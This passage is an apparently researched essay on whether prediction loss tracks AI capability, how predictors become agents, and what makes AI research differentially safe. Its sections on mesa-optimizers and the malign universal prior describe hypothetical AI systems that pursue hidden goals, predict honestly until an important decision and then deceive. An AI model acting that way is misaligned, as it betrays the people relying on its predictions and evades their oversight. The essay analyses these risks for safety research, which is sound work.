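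If researchers can reweight the loss for each task until it matches the scores, no result could disprove the claim that compression tracks capability. In the extreme case, they would count only the bits of the correct answers. The claim would then mean only that a model which predicts correct answers tends to give them, which adds little to our understanding of intelligence.

A better defense is that models usually improve on the important bits and the trivial ones together. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. Accuracy on five reading and common-sense tests, plotted against loss on ordinary text, fell on a single curve for all the runs. So did bits per byte of the correct answers to harder questions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found exceptions in three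 of its five groups of models, but I still expect most ordinary improvements to save both kinds of bits.

A project that deliberately changes which bits a model saves could affect the model's ability much more or much less than it affects the loss.

### Mistakes that the average hides

Averaging can hide a failure almost completely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple task in which a Transformer must copy a string of 0s and 1s. In the kinds of Transformer it covers, which include most current ones, changing one bit of a very long input barely changes the output probabilities. If a network confidently copies one such string, it will therefore produce the same output when one bit of the input is flipped, and that output will be wrong at that bit.

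The network is wrong in only one place, however, and numerical safeguards cap the penalty for a single bad prediction. If the cap is 20 bits, the mistake adds 0.02 bits per symbol to the average loss on a string of 1,000 symbols and 0.00002 on a string of a million. The average loss can therefore get as close to zero as you like while the network fails the task every time. Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small network and Google's Gemma 3 4B, using strings of 0s and strings of 0s that end in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the average losses on the two kinds of string drew closer together.

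Loss also mixes up being right with being sure. Take a yes-or-no task and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is:

loss = −a log₂ c − (1 − a) log₂(1 − c)

| Share of answers right | Probability given to its answer | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The model in the second row makes half as many mistakes as the one in the first, but it compresses worse because each mistake adds about 10 bits. As the third row shows, lowering the second model's confidence without changing any of its answers gives it the lowest loss of all. This is easy on familiar data, so overconfidence is a weak objection there.

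Nobody knows how much to lower a model's confidence on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues trained a network to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, accuracy rose as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, accuracy and loss were positively correlated, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. A richer test set doesn't fix this mismatch, because it appeared on the longer strings, which were already a richer test.

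### Epiplexity

In all these examples, loss measures what a model still can't predict. It doesn't measure how much the model had to learn to get there. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two by adding a time limit to the two-part code of minimum description length. Among all programs P that run within a time T, they take the program P* that minimizes

length(P) + E[−log₂ P(X)]

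where X is the data and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The two parts of the minimum have separate names:

- Epiplexity is length(P*), the number of bits in the best program. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can find in the data.
- Time-bounded entropy is E[−log₂ P*(X)], the number of bits needed to encode the data with that program. It measures what still looks random to the same observer.

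Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that alternates 0 and 1 is low in both. The output of a pseudorandom generator looks almost purely random to any efficient observer, even though a short program produced it.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell based on its own value and its two neighbors' values. The researchers trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 updates.

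| Rule | What the cells do | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeat a simple pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | Look random | High | Low |
| 54 | Form patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

The networks quickly reached a very low loss on rule 15, where there was little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30 and kept improving on rule 54 as they trained. Ranking them by loss would put the rule 15 network first, although the rule 54 network learned far more.

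No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network's loss is 5 bits per token on the first million tokens, 4 on the second million, and 3.5 on the third and fourth. The estimate is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 2 million bits. If the loss never falls, the estimate is zero. This method isn't rigorous, since it subtracts one upper bound from another.

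The more rigorous method, called requential coding, trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates. Each step adds only the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's to the code length, so the random details of the text add almost nothing. The total is the length of an actual code for the student. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the simple estimate and usually gives a value several times smaller, but the two mostly agree on which data have more structure. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that both require too much computation to use directly as a training signal, so developers can't simply train a network to maximize epiplexity.

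### A worse loss and better chess

The most direct evidence that a worse compressor can be more useful comes from chess. Finzi and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on records of online games, written either with the moves followed by the final board position or in the reverse order. Both formats contain the same information, so an ideal predictor with unlimited time would need the same number of bits for either.

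Real networks needed more bits when the final board position came before the moves. Getting the final position from the moves only requires applying them in order, but getting the moves from the final position requires working out how the game could have reached it. The board-first data also had higher epiplexity. With very little computing power the difference disappeared, presumably because small networks learned only surface patterns that both formats share.

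The researchers then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks were about equally accurate on hard chess puzzles, but the board-first network, despite its worse training loss, was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

The experiment is small, and part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the second task, the network receives a board and has to output something about it. The board-first network had been trained to read boards before writing anything, while the moves-first network had seen them only at the end. However, the moves-first network gained no advantage on the puzzles, even though they were presented as sequences of moves, which should have favored it.

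A defender can reply that the rule Lourie and colleagues tested, that equal loss means equal ability, applies only when the training data stay the same, and that the two formats are different data. The defender then keeps the rule but concedes that loss isn't enough to choose which data to train on, even when two datasets hold identical information. The defender could instead propose a broader test that includes recovering the moves from the board. The board-first network would presumably do better on that part, but people would include it only because they already wanted a model that understands positions.

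Evidence from language models is more favorable to the defender. Finzi and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment on models with 1.3 billion parameters, in which a program kept shifting the training towards whichever kinds of text the model was learning fastest. Such texts tend to have a higher loss because the model still has more to learn from them. The method raised estimated epiplexity, improved scores on seven tasks, and also improved the model's predictions on two outside collections of text. Compression of new text was therefore a good guide to task performance in this experiment, although training loss was a poor one.

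Epiplexity can't simply serve as the measure of ability either, because it counts how much structure a model has absorbed, whether or not that structure is useful. A model could raise it by learning the quirks of a thousand obscure file formats. Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task. Using epiplexity to measure ability would also mean no longer treating a shorter program as a sign of greater ability, since high epiplexity means that the best program is long.

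### AlphaZero

The chess experiment had games to compress, but AlphaZero, a program DeepMind described in 2018, started with none. It learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules, and became better than any human player. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the learning algorithm is also short, yet the finished network has tens of millions of parameters.

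AlphaZero's trained parameters contain almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can create the untrained network from a fixed random seed, and a slightly longer one can create it and then train it. The shortest descriptions of the two networks therefore differ by little more than the length of the rules of chess and the learning algorithm, yet training takes the network from playing like a beginner to beating world champions. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the idea that great ability has to come from compressing a lot of data, and to the idea that the length of the shortest description measures how much knowledge a system contains.

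Limiting computing time is a good reply to this case. A short program could play perfect chess only if it had practically unlimited time to search. A player that has to move within a minute needs stored knowledge of which positions are promising, and that takes up many megabytes. With a time limit, AlphaZero's parameters count as real structure that thousands of hours of computation produced.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows this trade-off between program length and computation time. They trained networks to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 updates. Networks that had to give the answer directly learned more about the moving patterns as their computing budget grew, so the estimated epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the estimate dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the simple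 rule repeatedly, which takes a shorter program but more computation.

With a time limit, a weaker version of the claim holds. A capable system must contain a lot of structure, and good compression is one way to acquire it. But the most capable system is no longer the one with the shortest description, because in a timed game AlphaZero, which has a long description, beats any short program that has to search from scratch.

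Calling AlphaZero's skill compression, as some people would, means choosing the record of its best play as the thing to compress. Every skilled player, human or machine, could pass a test chosen in that way. AlphaZero's network does learn by predicting which moves the program's own search will prefer and who will win. But these data didn't exist until AlphaZero played the games, and the search and the rules of winning determined what the network should predict. The same network trained on random games would have become an excellent predictor of random moves.

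## What turns a predictor into an agent

AlphaZero's network only estimates which moves are promising and who will win. To play chess, AlphaZero also needs a program around the network that tries out moves, compares their chances of winning and makes one. A language model needs similar additions before it can act. If an agent's capability comes mostly from these additions, better prediction could leave agents much as they are, but if it comes mostly from the predictor, every advance in prediction also makes agents more capable.

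### The parts of an agent

Imagine a program that predicts how long each road into a city will take at any time of day. However accurate it is, it doesn't drive anywhere. Someone could build an agent from it by adding:

- **Options:** a list of routes to choose among.
- **A criterion:** a rule for choosing, such as the earliest arrival.
- **A channel to the world:** control of a car, or a driver who follows the directions.

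AIXI has the same parts, and as with its reward-minimizing twin, better forecasts would serve a reversed criterion just as well.

A traffic forecast that thousands of drivers read also changes the traffic. The forecasting program still isn't an agent by this definition, because it doesn't choose its forecasts for their effects.

People add the missing parts to a language model in three main ways, often all at once.

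| Route | What the predictor supplies | What people add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Likely actions, and a goal implied by the text | An opening text, and someone to carry out the actions |
| Scaffold | The next step, given the results so far | A loop, tools, checks and a channel to the world |
| Post-training | Behavior that sometimes succeeds | Rewards that make successful behavior more likely |

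### Prompting a base model

Some of a base model's training text records what people did to achieve a goal. Suppose a prompt contains the start of a log in which a skilled administrator is repairing a server. The most likely continuation is the administrator's next command, and a model that predicts skilled people well will mostly produce commands that work. The model supplies both the possible commands and a kind of criterion for choosing among them, but that criterion is what this administrator would type, mistakes included. The command also has no effect on the server until someone runs it.

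Even a tiny prompt can have a large effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do nearly as well as its reinforcement-trained version if someone chooses the first two tokens of its answer. Different opening tokens also produced very different responses to safety-related requests. A base model's usual behavior therefore doesn't reliably show what it can do.

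It is easier to prompt a base model to reason through a problem than to work for hours on a software project. Pre-training data contain many worked solutions but almost no records of AI agents at work, so the model has much less to imitate on the software project.

### Putting the model in a scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary code that sends a model a task, runs the command the model produces, adds the result to the text and asks for the next command. This loop lets the model act on the world and respond when something fails.

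*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) describes an agentic system as a program, a model and an environment. The paper measures what each addition to the system contributes by counting how many fewer bits the system needs to reconstruct a target with that addition.

| Target | Addition | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | A program that reverses each line | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
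| Moves in human chess games | A list of legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Hidden parts of proteins | A similar protein as a template | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

These savings are large, but not all of them are gains in agency. The chess program discards illegal moves and scales up the probabilities of the legal ones. If a model puts a tenth of its probability on legal moves, this saves log₂(10), or 3.3 bits per move, which is about what the experiment found. But the ratios between the legal moves' probabilities stay the same, so the model is no better at telling good moves from bad ones.

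Another of their experiments comes closer to agency. The system altered known proteins to produce others that belong to a given family. In one version, a checker also reported which required pattern was missing, and the system could make up to two rounds of repairs. The success rate rose from 68% to 98%, and the average code length fell from 403 bits to 28. Nearly all of the reduction comes from having 30 fewer failures in 100 attempts, since each failure takes more than 1,000 bits to encode. Feedback from the environment clearly made the system better at bringing about an outcome, with no change to how it made its first proposals.

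Code length is most useful when a system almost always fails. Raising the chance of success from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10) shortens the code by 90 bits, although a table of success rates would show about zero for both. Qin and Zhang warn that their experiments are small and that the figures don't carry over to deployed agents.

The quality of the model also matters inside a scaffold. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one language model summarizes long documents and another answers questions from the summary. It calls the first model the compressor and the second the predictor, but both are trained to predict the next token, and the summaries are lossy.

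On questions about medical records, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter summarizer with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%. A larger answering model can't recover facts that the summary left out. About a third of the faulty summaries contained a wrong answer, a third contained no answer, and the rest left out necessary details. The larger summarizer also wrote much shorter summaries, so it used only 1.3% more computation per summary.

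The study is not enough to conclude that agents need good compression more than good prediction. It compares scaling one model from small to medium with scaling the other from large to very large, so diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. It also tested mostly question answering, with a single exchange between the two models. In a research system where the predictor also had to divide the work into subtasks, larger predictors consistently improved the reports, and planning work is closer to agency than answering from a summary.

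### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, which builds a criterion into the model's parameters, so the prompt no longer has to imply one. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested three small language models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds 3 to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. The models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that required a sequence of both, even with 64 attempts per problem.

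Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models. The third improved from 0% to 48% because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before the training, according to its training logs. When Qu first showed one of the other two models 100 worked examples of combined operations, its success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

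A model earns a reward only when it succeeds, so training has almost nothing to reinforce if success is very rare. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 64 attempts include a success about 6% of the time. If the chance is 1 in a million, that falls to less than 0.01%. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final outcomes are rewarded, any post-training method may in the worst case need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on the base model.

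*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and holds that pre-training sets the true ceiling on performance. This is hard to test because a finite number of attempts can't distinguish an absent ability from a very improbable one. If every improbable behavior counts as something the base model could already do, the ceiling excludes almost nothing. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) avoids the problem by judging a model by what it can produce in practice, within limits on sampling and training. By that standard, Qu's third model gained an ability, since it went from solving none of the test problems to solving half of them within 64 attempts.

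The best evidence on how prediction and rewards combine comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* took fine-tuned chess networks and trained them on puzzles, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. Networks with lower pre-training loss did better after this reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and success was −0.93 with a small amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a large amount. Networks trained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

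Rewards still had an effect of their own. On easy puzzles, they mostly reinforced correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, they sometimes raised the probability of correct moves from almost zero, but they also reinforced wrong moves. The networks learned to consider more moves without looking much further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions of more than five moves, which is a weakness for an agent because agents often have to plan many steps.

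One argument from October 2025 is that reinforcement learning scales poorly. According to OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning would need around 10,000 times more computation to match that gain. A likely reason is that an attempt of 10,000 tokens may receive only a single score of right or wrong, while prediction training gives feedback on every token.

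The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little of it. Raising spending on it from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training increases the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

The newer chess results partly support this argument. Each tenfold increase in reward training added about the same amount to the score, so equal gains required more and more computation. But the best share of computation to devote to reward training grew with the total, from 5% to 32% for one network, because pre-training had diminishing returns too. The argument also depended on pre-training having stalled, whereas frontier losses have been falling faster since early 2026. Better base models raise the starting point for reinforcement learning and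 may make it more efficient, so agents could keep improving even if reinforcement learning on a fixed base model scales poorly.

### Whether compression could produce an agent by itself

So far, people have added the criterion from outside, but training for prediction could also produce a network with a criterion of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most trained networks may be like bottle caps. The worry is that training could instead find a network that does its own searching, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

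Compression is one reason to expect this. Suppose a program has to get through a maze with 5,000 junctions, each with two exits. Listing the turns takes 5,000 bits. A program that searches for a way out might take 2,000, and it would also solve every other maze. A training process that favors short descriptions would therefore favor the search program, even if training included only one maze.

Variety adds to the pressure. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model in which training has a total effort P to spend and the network faces N situations, each needing a different policy. The effort that goes into choosing well in each situation is

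(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here x is the amount of search the network does for itself, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build that ability. Suppose each unit of search takes 100 units of training effort to build. With 10 situations, each one loses 10 units of tuning and gains only 1 unit of search, so training should produce fixed habits. With 1,000 situations, each one loses 0.1 units of tuning and gains 1 unit of search, so training should produce a network that searches.

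Text is extremely varied, and much of it comes from people pursuing goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can reason about people's choices could reuse that machinery to make its own.

Applying this to language models raises two problems. First, training improves a network through small changes, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training might never reach the complete one. Second, a network has limited time to compute each token, and when time is limited, stored knowledge beats a short program that has to search from scratch, as AlphaZero illustrates. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect time limits to discourage learned optimizers, but they note that this effect is weaker when a model can store intermediate results. A language model can store them by writing out its reasoning.

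A deeper problem is that a network can search without having a goal of its own. A network that predicts chess games might search for good moves when the player is strong and predict blunders when the player is weak. It would be using search only to predict, so its apparent goal would change with the player. A network with its own goal would pursue that goal whoever was playing.

But training on prediction doesn't guarantee the harmless version. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Anthropic researchers found that Claude predicts line breaks by tracking its position in the line along a curve in six dimensions and rotating the curve to make comparisons, a method that would be hard to guess from the training objective. A network could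 also learn an objective that matches the intended one only during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, which then heads for other red objects when the doors are blue.

Their argument is a reason to look for optimizers inside predictors, but it is not evidence that any exist. They wrote in 2019 that no system of the time contained a dangerous one. The argument also gives no reason to think that a slightly lower loss brings a network slightly closer to having goals.

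### Agents inside the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that even Solomonoff's perfect predictor could end up under the influence of agents. That predictor favors short programs, however long they take to run. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of them.
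2. The inhabitants work out that some of what happens in their universe forms the output of a program, and that people elsewhere may use such outputs to make predictions.
3. If they want influence over those people, they simulate them and arrange for the output to match the people's data.
4. Their program keeps its weight as long as its predictions are correct. At an important decision, the inhabitants change the output to suit themselves.

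The argument depends on whether such a program could be shorter than an honest one. Xu notes that people have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, in as few as 6 bytes. He guesses that a universe with intelligent life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Any program that fits all the data leading up to an important decision would be far longer, perhaps a million bytes, so the extra universe would add little. An honest program also needs bits to pick out one particular sensor on one particular planet. The universe's inhabitants can save some of those bits because they only care about places where someone is making an important prediction.

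If their program were 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have 1,024 times the weight. The two make identical predictions until the decision, so no earlier data could change that ratio. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't help much either, because the inhabitants might want only one false prediction at the right moment, even if making it confidently would destroy their program's weight.

Xu argues that cheating after a run of honest predictions need not make a program longer, because the program's inhabitants choose to cheat and nobody has to write that choice into the code. It is harder to explain how the inhabitants would know which part of their universe forms the output, since they can't observe the output from inside. The simulations might also take too many resources, or the inhabitants' influence and that of universes with different aims might cancel out.

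nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a computer program therefore can't use it, or exactly simulate anyone who does. They might still reason about it approximately, but this makes precise control harder to believe in.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it can assign strange explanations of its data a higher probability than a person would. But Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because many things would have to go right for the simulators. For example, life would have to evolve early in their universe, and they would need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish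 to influence other universes.

For real predictors, the strongest reply to Christiano's argument is that a language model doesn't have time to simulate a universe for billions of years before each token. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and still keeps a bound on its errors. Others respond that a search through fast programs could find a different predictor with its own goals, which is the same concern raised about learned optimizers. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a perfect predictor would be harmless, but we can infer very little from it about what happens as an ordinary model's loss falls.

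### What better prediction adds

On present evidence, better prediction mostly makes later agents more capable, rather than producing an agent by itself. In the chess experiments, networks with a lower loss solved more puzzles after the same reward training, but researchers supplied the puzzles and rewards. Releasing a better base model therefore probably makes other people's agents more capable, even if the model has no goals. Leaving out the scaffold and rewards offers little protection, because others can add them.

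The size of the effect depends on what limits the agent. Qu's models could already do both operations almost perfectly, so better predictions of either one alone would not have helped. They needed to learn to combine the operations, and 100 examples were enough for one model to start doing so. An advance in prediction could leave an agent's agentic capability almost unchanged if it improves skills the agent already has or doesn't use.

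## What it would mean for research to be differentially safe

An advance in prediction will usually make someone's agents a little more capable, even if nobody intended it. A researcher who hopes to improve safety therefore has to decide how much extra capability to accept for a given gain in safety.

### Bostrom's original idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that a ban on a commercially valuable technology would be nearly impossible to enforce completely, and that for something like self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. But societies have some control over how fast and in what order technologies develop, so he argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors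 while delaying biological weapons. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defense equally, unless a responsible country makes it.

Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, AI far smarter than people, to arrive early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. His argument leaves out that superintelligence might be less dangerous if safety researchers have more time to prepare for it.

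The idea is harder to apply in AI than in biotechnology. A vaccine and a pathogen are separate, so a laboratory can work on one and not the other. In AI, the same change to a network's training can make it both safer and more dangerous.

### Three standards

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use self-supervised learning as an example of this overlap. It makes models more accurate and lets them learn from less data, but it also helps them cope with unusual inputs and makes them easier to monitor. If safety research raises general capability as a side effect, they call the gain a capabilities externality. They discuss three standards that safety research might have to meet:

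1. Safety improves, and general capability does not.
2. Safety improves by more, per unit of capability, than it does through ordinary progress in AI.
3. The total risk falls.

Suppose ordinary progress adds 2 points of safety for every 10 points of capability, and a new training method adds 3 points of safety and 5 of capability. The method's ratio of safety to capability is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for ordinary progress, so the method passes the second standard. It fails the first because it adds 5 points of capability.

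Whether it passes the third depends on how much each point matters. If a point of safety removes as much risk as a point of capability adds, the method raises the total by 5 − 3 = 2 units. If a point of safety removes twice as much, the total falls by 6 − 5 = 1 unit. In symbols, let s and c be the method's gains in safety and capability, and s₀ and c₀ those of ordinary progress. Let a be the risk that a point of safety removes and b the risk that a point of capability adds. The standards are then:

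- First: s > 0 and c = 0
- Second: s/c > s₀/c₀
- Third: a·s > b·c

The third standard is the one people ultimately care about, but nobody knows a or b. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the risk as a hazard rate, the chance each month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. More capable models raise this rate and safety research lowers it. Nobody has measured how much a month of research lowers it, and this is the paper's central unknown.

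A researcher can avoid estimating a and b by meeting the first standard, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to more cautious researchers. They show that this is possible in anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate. A predictor that was easier to understand than current models, and only matched their loss at the same cost, would also come close to meeting the first standard.

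But the first standard can be too strict, because a safety method helps only if developers use it, and they are more likely to use one that also improves their product. A method that makes models worse may be adopted only by developers who were already careful. The ratio in the second standard also stops making sense if capability falls, as it may in weight-sparse models, which have most of their connections removed to make them easier to understand.

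Researchers also have to decide which capability to count. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, might greatly improve general capability while adding little agentic capability. It would fail the first standard if they count general capability, but could come close to passing if they count only agentic capability, which causes most of the worry.

### Why a good ratio may not be enough

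The second standard compares safety at the same level of capability. Ordinary progress brings 1 point of safety with every 5 points of capability, so the new method in the example leaves the world 2 points safer at that level than ordinary progress would. But the world also reaches that level half a year sooner, if ordinary progress adds 10 points of capability a year.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, thinks this lost time can outweigh the gain. Soares imagines that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning getting it to pursue the goals people intend, takes 1,000 person-years of research:

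- 900 person-years come in 5-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years.
- The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before and extra people can't speed it up.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces side by side. Now suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, which is 90% of the total, but also brings AGI forward by two years. That leaves 24 years, which is too little time to finish the long pieces, so the project has made success impossible.

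A claim such as "two units of alignment for every unit of capability" treats all alignment work as interchangeable. Soares suspects that people who make this claim are mostly advancing work that can be done in parallel, such as observing how current models behave, while using up years that theorists need to find the right concepts. He is more favorable to some theoretical research that could also advance capabilities, because it mostly contributes to this slower conceptual work.

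The figures are invented, and Soares calls this a toy model, but it still refutes the general claim that a good ratio is enough. How much it matters in practice depends on whether alignment has long steps that nobody can shorten. Twenty-five years is a guess about human researchers, and AI systems might need much less. However, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. The long steps could then remain the bottleneck even if each took far less than 25 years.

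The harm also depends on how much sooner a project makes AGI arrive. A small improvement in prediction might bring AGI forward by a day rather than two years. Nobody knows the deadline well enough to say that a particular day doesn't matter, but a project that brings AGI forward by a day needs a much smaller benefit to justify it.

### Whether safety work needs more capable models

Many people who work on capabilities make the opposite argument, that safety research needs advanced models. It's hard to study how an AI might deceive its supervisors if no existing AI is capable enough to try. Talented people and money may also come to safety research only when the problem looks urgent. And capable models can do some of the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that safety researchers get much more done with current models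 than they could a few years earlier.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems don't require better models, and that few people are working on them. Capabilities research has plenty of people, so safety researchers can let others build the models and then use them. Soares adds that dangerous models may arrive very soon after the first really informative ones, since several groups are likely to make the same discoveries at about the same time.

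Safety researchers may need better models without needing them sooner. Suppose models good enough to study will arrive in 2 years and dangerous ones in 6, which leaves 4 years for the research. If an advance in prediction brings both dates forward by a year, researchers still have 4 years with the useful models but lose a year of preparation. The advance helps only if it widens the gap between the two dates, or if the extra attention and AI assistance are worth more than the lost year.

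*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, safety researchers learn less from models at each level of capability. Much of safety research consists of evaluating and auditing existing models, and racing leaves less time for this before the next level arrives. The need for capable models is therefore also a reason to spend longer studying the ones that already exist.

The case for speeding up progress is stronger when it concerns one particular ability. A model that was much better at finding mistakes in other models' reasoning, but no better at carrying out plans, could bring forward the date when models become useful without bringing forward the date when they become dangerous. General improvements in prediction are unlikely to be that selective.

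### Taking capability out of a safety score

All three standards require a way to measure safety separately from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks do this. The title is their word for presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on capability benchmarks. The study used 12, including MMLU, mathematics tests and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.
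2. Rescale each benchmark so that the models' average is 0 and the variance is 1. This stops a benchmark from dominating just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's value on it is its capabilities score.
4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

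If there were only two capability benchmarks and their scores rose together, the capabilities score would be (z₁ + z₂)/√2, where z₁ and z₂ are the rescaled scores. A model one standard deviation above average on both would get 1.41, while a model one standard deviation above on the first and one below on the second would get 0.

In the actual study, this number accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. The table shows some of the results for chat models, with measures reversed where necessary so that a higher score is always safer.

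| Safety measure | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Is as confident as it should be | +0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
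| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability, and that a developer could raise these scores just by training a bigger model.

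Better prediction alone may cause some of these patterns. Even among base models, the correlation was about +0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy. A better predictor of text may be better at working out which answer the user wants to hear.

The calibration result shows how much the choice of measure matters. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what actually happens, so lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence q and is right a fraction r of the time, its score is:

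(q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence has no calibration error and scores 0.21. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 100% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate, even though it is overconfident. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and only 0.20 for the calibration error alone. Loss has the same weakness, so a lower loss can't show that a model has become better calibrated.

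### What the correlations leave out

Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be bad. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is independent of capability. The biosecurity test is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so a developer can raise the score only by removing some of that knowledge or training a less capable model.

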